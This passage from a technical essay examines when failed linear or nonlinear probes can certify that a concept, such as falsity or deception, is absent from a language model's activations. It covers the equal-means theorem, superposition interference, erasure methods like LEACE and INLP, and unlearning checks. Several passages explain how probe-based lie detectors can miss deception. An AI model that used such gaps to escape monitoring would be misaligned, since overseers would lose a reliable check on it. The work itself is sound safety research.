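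Unlabelled data cannot determine λ, because λ depends on how the concept relates to the activations in T. Suppose the model represents factual slips along one direction and deliberate deception along another. Even if no linear probe could separate S from T well, so that D was near zero, the best boundary for one population could be useless on the other. Some of Levinstein and Herrmann's truth probes fell below chance on negated statements, which shows how far the error can rise on a population that seems only slightly different. A large λ means that no single linear probe works well on both populations, but the layer may still encode the concept clearly in each.

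## What it proves when no linear boundary is found

Suppose the auditor has fitted linear probes of every kind to plenty of labelled statements, and none works. This can mean that no flat boundary divides the sample without error, or that none does better than guessing. Failing to divide the sample perfectly shows little. Two finite sets of points have no separating boundary exactly when some weighted average of one set coincides with some weighted average of the other. By Cover's theorem, points in general position can always be separated until the sample exceeds 4,097 statements. In a much larger sample, one mislabelled statement can be enough to make perfect separation impossible.

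Failing to beat a guess that ignores the activations is more informative. A concept is linearly guarded if no linear predictor can beat such a guess under any convex measure of error. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this happens exactly when all classes have the same mean activation.

### The equal-means theorem

Let Z be 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one, and let p be the share of false statements. A linear predictor gives each activation x a score s = w·x + b, and a loss function L(s, z) sets the penalty for giving the score s to a statement with label z. The loss is convex if the penalty for an average of scores never exceeds the average of their penalties. Logistic loss, squared error and the soft maximum-margin classifier's penalty are all convex. The benchmark for linear guardedness is the lowest average loss of any constant predictor,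 which gives every statement the same score.

Belrose and colleagues show that the following conditions are equivalent, provided the activations have finite means and both classes occur:

- The activations linearly guard the concept.
- The class means are equal: μ₁ = μ₀.
- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.
- Every linear score has the same average in both classes.

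The proof that equal means imply guardedness rests on Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Suppose two false statements score −1 and +3. Their logistic losses are 1.31 and 0.05, which average 0.68. A single false statement at their average score, +1, has a loss of only 0.31. Applying the inequality within each class gives

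average loss ≥ p·L(w·μ₁ + b, 1) + (1 − p)·L(w·μ₀ + b, 0).

The right-hand side is the loss the predictor would have if we replaced each activation with its class mean. If both class means equal μ, both scores on the right equal c = w·μ + b. The right-hand side is then the loss of a predictor that always outputs c, which can't be lower than the benchmark. This holds for every w and b, so no linear predictor beats the best constant.

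For the converse, take logistic loss and start from the best constant predictor, which gives every statement the probability p of being false. The gradient of the average loss with respect to w, at w = 0, is

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

If the means differ, moving w a small step from zero in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant predictor. The covariance between the activation and the label is p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), so zero covariance and equal means are the same condition.

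A two-class concept is "linearly absent" exactly when its class means are equal. Because of this theorem, the auditor only has to check whether the vector μ₁ − μ₀ is zero, instead of searching over infinitely many directions. For a concept with more than two classes, such as part of speech, every class mean must equal the overall mean.

### Accuracy and AUROC when the means are equal

The number of misclassified statements is not a convex loss, because each misclassified statement counts as exactly one error, however far its score is from the threshold. So the theorem doesn't limit a probe's accuracy.

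Suppose that along one direction, 90% of true statements have the value −1 and 10% have +9. Among false statements, 90% have the value +1 and 10% have −9. Both means are zero, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. If nothing else distinguishes the classes, the activations linearly guard the concept. Yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of statements correctly. The AUROC is 0.81, since a random false statement has a higher value than a random true one only if each belongs to the majority of its class.

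Every fitting method from the first section misses this boundary, even though the boundary classifies nine in ten statements correctly. With balanced classes, a constant predictor has a logistic loss of 0.693. Giving the direction a weight of 0.1 raises the loss to 0.704, because the few statements on the wrong side lie nine times as far out as the rest. Logistic regression therefore returns a weight of zero. The difference of means, the LDA direction and the soft maximum-margin classifier's weight are also zero. The strict maximum-margin classifier doesn't exist because the classes overlap. An auditor who ran all four methods would report chance performance.

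In a more extreme case, 1% of each class lies at a distance of 99 on the wrong side of the threshold, and the rest lies at a distance of 1 on the correct side. The means are still equal, and the threshold is 99% accurate. Accuracy can get arbitrarily close to 100% but can't reach it while the means are equal, because a boundary that separates every true statement from every false one also separates their means.

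He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AUROC in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. When the class means are equal, a probe fitted to its optimum under a strictly convex loss outputs a constant, so its AUROC on its fitting data is exactly 0.5. Other linear scores on the same activations may still rank the classes well. Similarly, a threshold on a linear score can distinguish the classes even when every linear score has the same average in both. In the skewed example, the average score is zero in both classes, but a threshold at zero flags 90% of false statements and 10% of true ones.

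Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, describe a related gap between loss and accuracy. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 50.1% has a logistic loss of 0.691, almost the same as guessing, but is always right. They therefore define a separate condition based on accuracy, which requires that no linear classifier beat the majority guess by more than ε. When the classes are balanced, this condition also limits how differently any linear classifier can treat true and false statements. Its accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the rates at which it outputs yes for true and for false statements, so if no linear classifier exceeds 51% accuracy, those rates can't differ by more than two percentage points.

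An accuracy bound of this kind is closer to what the auditor wants, but it is harder to establish. Checking for equal means only requires comparing two vectors, but finding the flat boundary with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general. Limiting the influence of extreme values before fitting is a partial check that takes little compute. In the skewed example, replacing each value with its sign moves the class means from zero to −0.8 and +0.8, and every standard probe then works.

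### Information that needs a bent boundary

Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate the second gap with four clusters of activations, one in each quadrant of a plane. If the clusters are equal and centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), this is the earlier example, where the concept is whether two ±1 entries agree. The two classes therefore have the same mean.

A flat boundary can still separate one cluster from the other three. The rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 flags only the cluster at (1, 1), so it classifies three of the four clusters correctly, or 75% of the points. A classifier that uses the quadrant gets every point right. The score x₁ + x₂ has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because one positive cluster lies above all the negatives and the other lies below them. An auditor who looked only at AUROC would see chance performance, even though the probe catches half of the positive cases with no false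 alarms.

If x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1, the network's next layer can easily compute whether their signs agree. Many networks use units that output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one such unit computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes −x₁ − x₂. Their outputs add up to 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. A concept that is not linearly separable in one layer can therefore be linearly separable in the next.

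Ravfogel and colleagues ask whether a linear classifier trained on guarded activations for a different task, such as judging whether a review is positive, can reveal the concept through its output. The answer depends on how many labels the classifier chooses between.

With two labels, they prove that if no probe can predict the concept from the activations, none can predict it from the answer of a linear classifier for another task. The proof assumes that each probe outputs one of two fixed probabilities, say 90% or 10%, depending on which side of its boundary the activation falls. The classifier for the other task also divides the activations with a flat boundary. Anyone who sees only its yes or no can keep the answer, reverse it or ignore it. Each of these amounts to using another linear classifier on the original activations, which by assumption can't predict the concept.

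Equal means do not guarantee that assumption. When a probe can report only 90% or 10%, its loss depends only on its accuracy, so guardedness against this family means that no linear classifier beats the majority guess. The four clusters have equal means but fail this condition, and the concept is present at every point where x₁ + x₂ > 1. An auditor who has established only that the means are equal therefore can't rely on the two-label result.

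With more labels, a classifier's output can reveal the concept completely. A four-label classifier with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) identifies the quadrant an activation lies in, and the quadrant determines the concept. For the activation (0.9, −1.1), the scores are −0.2, −2.0, 0.2 and 2.0, so the classifier picks the fourth label, which is the correct quadrant. Each score is linear and has the same average in both classes, but picking the largest is a nonlinear step. The general theorem applies when several flat boundaries divide the data into regions that each contain only one value of the concept. Some classifier with as many labels as regions then recovers nearly all of the information about the concept. In an experiment on gender in short biographies, four to eight labels were enough.

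A language model ends with a linear classifier that picks the next token from a vocabulary of thousands. Even at the last layer, where only this classifier remains, a linearly guarded concept can influence which token the model produces. Belrose and colleagues argue that guardedness would stop a model from using a concept if the concept were guarded against a family of classifiers that was expressive enough relative to the model. Linear classifiers are not expressive enough at any layer followed by nonlinear computation.

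A failed nonlinear probe is open to the same doubt as a failed linear one, unless the representation and the concept are fully independent across the population. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives this independence as a condition that would be enough to establish absence, but activations rarely satisfy it, for the reasons explained in the first section. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes edited activations on which small neural networks performed at chance while a maximum-margin classifier with a curved boundary was about 80% accurate. After a step that reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as that classifier. The information had been present before this step, and the networks had missed it because they were hard to train.

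### What a sample can show about the means

The theorem concerns population means, but the auditor only has a sample, and no sample can show that two population means are exactly equal. Sample means of activations are almost never exactly equal, even when the labels are assigned at random. Editing the activations can make them equal, but, as He and colleagues note, the equality then holds for the data used to fit the edit and not necessarily for new data.

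A sample can show that the difference is small. In the most favourable case from the previous section, both classes are Gaussian and equally common, and their shared covariance matrix is known to be the identity. The squared distance between the two sample means then averages Δ² + 4d/n, so subtracting 4d/n gives an estimate of Δ². If this estimate is exactly zero with 10,000 statements in 4,096 dimensions, its standard error of about 0.04 puts a 95% upper bound of about 0.06 on Δ². Δ is then at most 0.25, and no linear probe has an AUROC above about 0.57.

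This bound covers every direction, because Δ measures the separation along the best one. Under the same assumptions, certifying that no linear probe on a layer has an AUROC above 0.55, as in the first section's example, would take about 20,000 statements. Halving the bound on Δ takes about four times as many statements, so the bound approaches zero but never reaches it.

Without the Gaussian assumption, a bound on the difference in means doesn't bound accuracy or AUROC, as the skewed example shows. Even the bound on the means requires a limit on how large activations can get, because otherwise a kind of statement too rare to appear in the sample could shift a class mean by any amount. Many language models rescale activations to a fixed length before each layer processes them, so an auditor can get such a limit by probing the rescaled vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues leave precise guarantees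 for guardedness on finite data sets to future work.

True and false statements can also have equal means overall but different means within subgroups. Suppose 80% of the false statements are about geography and 20% about history, with the proportions reversed for the true ones. Along some direction, geography statements average +1 and history statements average −1. If falsity made no difference within a topic, the false statements would average 0.6 and the true ones −0.6, and a probe would pick up the topic. The overall means can be equal only if something cancels this difference, as would happen if the false statements averaged 1.2 below the true ones within each topic.

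In that case, the fact that the overall means are equal is evidence that the activations encode falsity. If nothing else varies along the direction, a probe that treats low values as false ranks the statements perfectly within each topic. Across both topics, its AUROC is 0.36, worse than chance. Only 32% of false–true pairs are on the same topic, so the overall AUROC depends mostly on pairs that mix topics.

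He and colleagues prove the general result for two binary labels. If the labels are associated and the activations carry a linear signal for the first, the class means for the second can't be equal both overall and within each group defined by the first. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports an example in biographies labelled by profession and gender, where most editing methods that met the overall linear constraint left gender highly predictable within professions. An auditor should therefore compare class means within topics, formats and other known groups as well as overall, although this can miss a concept that is readable only within an unlabelled group.

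### Features that a layer stores linearly but a probe misreads

So far the activations could have any structure. Much research on language models assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which a layer stores its features as directions and adds them up. A feature here is a property of the text, such as mentioning a cat, that has a numerical strength for each input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions,

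x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j in the text and aⱼ is its direction. Linear accessibility means that for each feature i there is a probe vector bᵢ whose reading bᵢ·x is within a small tolerance of zᵢ. People have often treated these claims as equivalent, but linear representation doesn't guarantee linear accessibility.

The difficulty arises because there may be far more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Substituting the sum into the reading gives

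bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. Each of those terms is interference. Suppose the auditor scales the probe so that its own feature gives a reading of 1. If twenty other features are also active at full strength, and each adds −0.05 to the reading, the total interference is −1 and the probe reads zero. The feature is present, the layer stores it along a direction, and the probe misses it. If each of the twenty adds +0.05 instead, the probe reads 1 on a text that lacks the feature.

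The number of dimensions a layer needs to avoid this depends on whether the decoder must be linear. If there are m features, of which at most k are active in any one text, classical results on compressed sensing show that about k·log(m/k) dimensions suffice for nonlinear decoding. The decoder computes the combination of features with the smallest total strength that reproduces the activation, and under these conditions that combination is exactly the true one. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that about k²·log m dimensions suffice and that at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the requirement for nonlinear decoding and roughly quadruples it for linear decoding.

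The factor k² comes from keeping each overlap small. The total interference from k features stays below a tolerance ε if each overlap is below ε/k. Random directions have overlaps below μ when the number of dimensions is about (log m)/μ², and setting μ = ε/k gives k²·(log m)/ε².

The lower bound is harder to prove because well-chosen probe vectors might do better than random directions. Garg and colleagues arrange the responses of every probe to every feature in an m-by-m table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, but the table's rank can't exceed the number of dimensions. A theorem by Alon shows that a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. Applying this to every large subset of features and counting the interfering pairs shows that there is a probe that at least 2k features each disturb by more than ε/k. At least k of these disturbances have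 the same sign, so a text with those k features pushes the probe's reading beyond the tolerance.

The lower bound also holds for probes that only have to detect whether a feature is present. It remains quadratic even with a threshold or a standard activation function added to the linear probe.

These results are worst-case because they require every probe to be right about every possible combination of k features. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) shows that about k·log m dimensions are enough to be right about one fixed combination with high probability when the directions are random.

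| What the decoder must get right | Dimensions, leaving out constants |
|---|---|
| Every combination, with nonlinear decoding | k·log(m/k) suffice |
| Every combination, with linear decoding | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) necessary, k²·log m sufficient |
| One fixed combination with high probability, with linear decoding | k·log m suffice |

The difference is large at realistic sizes. With a million features, twenty of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and no other noise, Vompa's formula gives a 99% chance of reading a given combination correctly at about 3,100 dimensions. The random construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 103,000 dimensions to guarantee that every combination is read correctly. The auditor's model has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two.

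In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016, and the interference from twenty randomly chosen features has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is small compared with a signal of 1. But among a million random directions, about 700 have an overlap of −0.05 or lower with any given probe, and a text that strongly activates twenty of those would hide the feature from the probe. A probe for lying could therefore work on nearly all the lies in a test set and still miss a kind of lie that happens to activate those directions too.

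A probe can also look better than it is when it is tested on concepts that often occur together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions, so that each helps a decoder read the other. The decoder doesn't get that help with "Christmas in July".

Interference alone doesn't make a feature linearly absent in the sense of the equal-means theorem. If a feature is either on or off and varies independently of all the others, the mean activation with the feature differs from the mean without it by exactly aᵢ, so some linear predictor beats a constant guess. The means could be equal only if the other features changed in frequency along with this one, in exactly the proportions that cancel aᵢ. A probe affected by interference therefore usually works on average but fails on some inputs. This weakens the claim that a concept is absent from one input more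 than the claim that a layer lacks it.

Heavier crowding can make linear probes fail more generally. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested this on artificial data with known concepts. With 10,000 underlying variables, linear probes scored below 0.1 on a measure of how well they recovered the true concepts, even though they were trained on the true values. A nonlinear method that searched for a sparse combination scored at least 0.83 at every size tested, with an accuracy of at least 97%. But that method was given the true feature directions, which an auditor of a real model doesn't have. When the directions had to be learned from the data, finding them became the main obstacle.

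How far real language models store features in this way is unsettled. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) develop a theory in which features have directions and some decoder, not necessarily a linear one, can recover them. They tested it with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features that an autoencoder with 4,096 directions found also appeared in all five larger autoencoders, which had up to 131,072. This supports a stable set of stored features, but it doesn't show how many of them a linear probe would misread. Sparse autoencoders are also an imperfect check on a failed probe because, as Vompa points out, the standard kinds read features with a single linear step and are subject to the same interference.

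These nonlinear decoders all run in reasonable time. However, Belrose and colleagues note that in the worst case, activations could encode a concept cryptographically, so that no efficient probe would find it.

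## Experiments that remove a concept and test what remains

When linear probes fail on unedited activations, an auditor doesn't know whether the concept is there. Erasure experiments therefore start with activations in which linear probes do find the concept. Researchers edit these activations until linear probes fail, then look for the concept with a nonlinear probe, within subgroups, or in the behaviour of a model that runs on the edited activations. If they find the concept, the linear probes failed on activations that contained it.

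This kind of experiment can show that a concept may be present even when no linear probe works, but it can't measure how often this happens in practice. The edit removes the part of the concept that linear probes can use and leaves the rest, whereas an unedited layer on which linear probes fail may contain no information about the concept.

### How INLP and LEACE edit activations

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a concept with two classes, it works as follows:

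1. Fit a linear probe to the activations and call its weight vector w.
2. Replace each activation x with x − (w·x/‖w‖²)w. This removes the component along w, so the probe now gives every activation the same score.
3. Fit a new probe to the edited activations and return to step 2. Stop when no new probe beats the majority guess.

Each new w is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so n rounds remove n dimensions. One round is rarely enough. Linear guardedness requires removing δ = μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the class means, and a fitted probe usually points in a somewhat different direction. If w is at 45° to δ, the first round leaves δ at 71% of its original length, and the next probe can use what remains.

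By the equal-means theorem, projecting out δ once should be enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares this single projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection protected about as well against linear classifiers and disturbed the rest of the space less, measured by how many words' nearest neighbours changed.

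LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues built on the theorem, also takes one step, but makes the smallest edit that will do. For two classes, the formula in *LEACE* reduces to

x′ = x − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of all activations, both classes together. The formula combines three operations. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction in which the rescaled class means differ, and undoes the rescaling. The term δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is, up to a constant factor, the activation's LDA score measured from the average. LEACE therefore slides each activation along δ until its LDA score is average, which moves both class means to μ.

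The size of the edit can differ a lot between methods. Suppose the activations are centred at zero and have two uncorrelated entries with variances 100 and 1, and the class means differ by 1 in each entry. Projecting out δ changes the activations by a mean squared distance of 50.5. LEACE changes them by 2.0, because how far it moves each activation depends mostly on the low-variance entry.

### Nonlinear probes after erasure

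Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a fixed list of word vectors. They labelled 7,500 words as male-biased and 7,500 as female-biased, according to how far each vector pointed along the difference between "he" and "she". A linear classifier distinguished the two groups without error. After 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy was 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Nonlinear classifiers can therefore detect a concept after linear erasure, even when, as here, the concept was defined by a linear measurement on the original vectors.

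He and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026 on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for attributes such as smiling. They took activations from four image models and chose 85 pairs of attributes, with one in each pair as the task and the other as the concept to erase. They fitted LEACE to photographs of one group of people, fitted new probes to edited activations from a second group, and tested the probes on a third. The AUROCs for the erased attribute, averaged over the pairs, were as follows.

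| Probe | Tested on | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The data used to fit both LEACE and the probe | 0.500 |
| Linear | New people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network | New people | 0.863–0.903 |

The first row is 0.500 because equal class means force that value on the fitting data, so an auditor learns nothing by checking an erasure there. The second row is slightly above chance because LEACE has to estimate δ from a sample. In rescaled coordinates, the remaining squared difference between the class means on new data is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the sample size. It does not depend on the strength of the original signal, provided that signal was strong relative to the estimation error.

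The third row is stronger evidence than the injectivity theorem from the first section, because the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function that recovers the concept might be. In the third row, a small network learned such a function from labelled examples, and it worked on people who were not in those examples.

Even less nonlinearity can be enough to recover an erased concept. In the biography experiment from the previous section, Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations with RLACE, which searches for a projection that defeats the best linear predictor. On the edited activations, linear predictors of gender were at most two percentage points more accurate than guessing the majority gender. The researchers then trained two linear classifiers in sequence. The first sorted each biography into one of K categories with no fixed meaning, and the second predicted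 gender from the category alone. The pair is in effect a tiny neural network with K hidden units, and with K between 4 and 8 it recovered almost all the information about gender.

This is a worst case because the categories were free to encode gender. The researchers also trained ordinary classifiers to distinguish the two professions in each of 15 pairs. These classifiers' outputs revealed much less about gender than the original activations did. Linear erasure can therefore substantially limit what a simple classifier with an unrelated purpose reveals about a concept, but it offers little protection against someone who is looking for that concept.

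### What remains within groups

Belrose and colleagues also used biographies labelled by gender and profession. They applied LEACE to one activation per biography from BERT's last layer, after which logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. They then tested whether a profession classifier still treated women and men differently. For each profession, they computed the true-positive gap, which is the difference between the share of women and the share of men in that profession whom the classifier classified correctly. They summarised the gaps across professions by their root mean square.

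| | Original activations | After LEACE | After LEACE, profession classifier refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on profession | 79.3% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| True-positive gap | 0.198 | 0.084 | 0.158 |

The gap fell by more than half but did not disappear. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women was 0.867 before the edit and 0.392 after it. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited activations undid about two thirds of the improvement.

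This is consistent with the chance-level result for gender, because that result concerns all women and all men, while the true-positive gap compares women and men within a profession. If the activations were independent of gender within every profession, the gap would be zero apart from sampling noise. Noise inflates a root mean square when some professions have few members, so the 0.158 partly reflects noise as well as what the activations contain. But noise alone would not explain why the gap nearly doubled when the researchers refitted the classifier.

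*Null It Out* proposes a variant of INLP for this problem, in which each round fits its probe to a single randomly chosen profession.

He and colleagues directly measured what remains within groups, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand and an image model trained on chest X-rays. The concept to erase was whether the image shows a chest tube, and the permitted task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others, so someone who knows only the diagnosis can rank images by tube status with an AUROC of 0.886.

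After LEACE, most of the information about the tube within each diagnosis was still available. Among images with the same diagnosis, a probe that also received the diagnosis reached 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), compared with 0.870 before the edit. The stronger of a linear and a nonlinear probe for the tube reached 0.804 after the edit. Because that is lower than 0.886, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the activations reveal nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis.

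The edit also hid information that it was meant to leave alone. The AUROC of a linear probe for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731, but that of a nonlinear probe fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. This happened because most patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, so the mean difference between images with and without a tube reflects both the tube and the pneumothorax. LEACE removes this combined difference, including much of the direction that a linear probe for pneumothorax needs. An auditor with only linear probes would have greatly overestimated how much information about pneumothorax was gone.

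He and colleagues therefore designed a version of LEACE that removes the differences within each diagnosis and leaves the difference between diagnoses. The linear probe for pneumothorax still scored 0.865. But the tube remained about as easy to detect within diagnoses as before, at 0.767, because the new version also doesn't protect against nonlinear probes.

A different edit from earlier work takes the overall mean difference in activations between images with and without a tube, and subtracts it from every image with a tube. This raised the nonlinear probe's AUROC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited activations. That difference includes the effect of pneumothorax, so among patients who all have a pneumothorax, the edit shifts the activations of those with a tube too far, and the probe can detect the tube from the shift.

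The medical evidence comes from a single pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. The CelebA results make it less likely that the finding is peculiar to the medical data set. Within groups that shared the task label, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original advantage over chance.

### Erasing a concept to see whether a model uses it

A probe fitted after erasure shows what information remains. To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers can erase it at one layer, run the later layers on the edited activations and see whether the output gets worse. Elazar and colleagues called this amnesic probing. Its conclusions depend on the edit removing the concept and nothing else.

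Belrose and colleagues repeated one of these experiments on BERT. They tried to remove part of speech, labelled with 18 tags such as noun and verb, and measured behaviour by how well BERT predicted a hidden word. They ran 20 rounds of INLP, each removing 18 dimensions. This removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but a linear probe still predicted part of speech better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags.

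The two edits led to different conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech. INLP harmed predictions most when applied at layer 6. LEACE changed them only mildly up to layer 8 and harmed them most at layer 11. INLP had deleted nearly half of the activation, so its result could reflect the loss of information other than part of speech. Linear probes for part of speech work best at layers earlier than 11, so a concept may matter most to the output at a different layer from the one where it is easiest to decode.

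In larger language models, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer. Editing one layer changes the activations in all later ones, so they fitted LEACE to the first layer, passed the edited activations to the second, fitted LEACE there, and so on. The table shows the average number of bits each model needed to encode one byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is a similar erasure method that ignores correlations between the entries of an activation. The last column is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

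| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions did almost no harm. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded part of speech, and add that they would have overestimated this reliance if they had used only SAL. The figures for Pythia 12B suggest that LEACE may overestimate it too. After the edit, that model did worse than a predictor that ignores context, which losing part of speech alone shouldn't cause. Some of the damage probably occurs because the edited activations are unlike any that the later layers received in training.

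### Why a probe can learn the wrong feature

INLP works only if its probes learn the concept's direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that a probe can fail to learn this direction even in ideal conditions. They assumed that some entries of the activation hold the concept's feature, other entries hold features for a different task, and the concept's feature alone separates the classes perfectly. A maximum-margin probe will still put weight on the task features if those features also separate the points nearest to the boundary.

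Four points are enough to show this. Let c be the concept's feature and m the task feature.

| Class | c | m |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 3 | −1 |
| Negative | −1 | −1 |
| Negative | −3 | 1 |

The sign of c always matches the class, while the sign of m matches it only half the time. A boundary that uses c alone has a margin of 1, set by the first and third points. Weighting c and m equally raises the margin to √2, or about 1.41. The maximum-margin probe therefore gives half its weight to m, even though m does not predict the concept over the whole data set.

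The general proof works by tilting the boundary away from the concept's feature by a small angle θ. Points on the margin gain an amount proportional to θ, because the task feature also puts them on the correct side, and lose only an amount proportional to θ² from the reduced weight on the concept's feature. All other points start further from the boundary, so a small enough tilt keeps them outside the margin, and the margin grows. Logistic regression has the same problem, because on separable data its direction converges to the maximum-margin one if training continues long enough.

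Removing the direction found by such a probe damages the activations. In the example, projecting out the equal-weight direction replaces c with (c − m)/2 and m with (m − c)/2. The points that started at c = 3 and c = −3 now have c = 2 and c = −2, so the concept is still there. A task classifier that reads only m used to ignore the concept, but now depends on it as much as on the task. A second round removes the concept, but it also removes everything else, because the example has only two dimensions.

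Kumar and colleagues checked these predictions on real text with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. In one task, a classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never". They trained the classifier only on examples without negation words so that it would not learn to use the concept, which means a correct erasure should not have lowered its accuracy. They then varied the share of examples in which the contradiction and negation labels agree. At 50%, when the labels were uncorrelated, the classifier still worked after INLP. At every higher share they tried, INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to chance. On two data sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

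Stopping INLP as soon as the task classifier's accuracy began to drop did not solve the problem. In an artificial task with 80% agreement, changing the concept in the input at that point moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before any erasure. Under amnesic probing, the drop in accuracy would have counted as evidence that the original classifier used the concept, although it did not.

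Kumar and colleagues found a related failure in adversarial removal, which trains a network to do its task while defeating a probe for the concept. If the task and concept labels agree in 80% of examples, a probe can be 80% accurate by using the task features alone, so its accuracy stops falling at about that level even if the concept's own feature is gone. The researchers prove that a linear probe can have the same accuracy on activations that contain the concept's feature as on activations that don't. In their experiments, probe accuracy stopped falling near the level that task features alone could produce, while the classifiers still relied on the concept.

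Probes can also report a concept that is absent. Kumar and colleagues fitted probes for a concept to a network trained on a task that didn't require it. Accuracy was about 50% when the concept and task labels were uncorrelated, and rose steadily with the correlation. Such a probe can also miss a concept that is present, so a certificate of absence based on it could be wrong. Suppose the labels agree in 90% of the training examples and the probe has learned only the task feature. It is 90% accurate but wrong in every case where the labels disagree. Similarly, if the lies in an auditor's training data are mostly about geography and the honest statements mostly about history, a low score for a new statement may mean only that it is about history.

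The remedy is to measure recall separately on cases that break the correlation. Kumar and colleagues propose such a score, which compares the probe's accuracy on those cases with that of a probe fitted to data in which the task label never varies.

### Failed probes as evidence of unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model by changing its weights. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and trained models to unlearn that knowledge. They offered the failure of linear probes to recover it as evidence that it was gone.

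The erasure results give two reasons to doubt that inference. First, the unlearning method trained the model to push its activations for hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. If those activations become nearly identical, a probe that reads them will fail because of how the method works, much as a linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. Second, the probe reads the model's activations for a particular question, whereas the knowledge is stored in the weights. The model might keep a fact in its weights but fail to retrieve it for that question, and a linear probe would then not find it in the activations.

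In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger recovered most of the information that the unlearning methods they studied had supposedly removed.

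## Experiments on models whose hidden contents are known

To test whether linear probes miss concepts in unedited networks, researchers need independent evidence that a network contains a concept. They can train a network on a task it could hardly do without the concept, or add the concept by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on chosen examples). If a probe then finds nothing, they know it missed the concept.

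Researchers who plant a concept in a model have an advantage over an auditor because they can label every input for that concept and fit a probe to the labels. An auditor who suspects a model of hiding something has labels only for substitutes, such as true and false statements.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played and did not include the board or the rules. The move the model ranked highest was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. Which moves are legal depends on where the discs lie, so the researchers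 had good reason to expect that the model represented the board internally.

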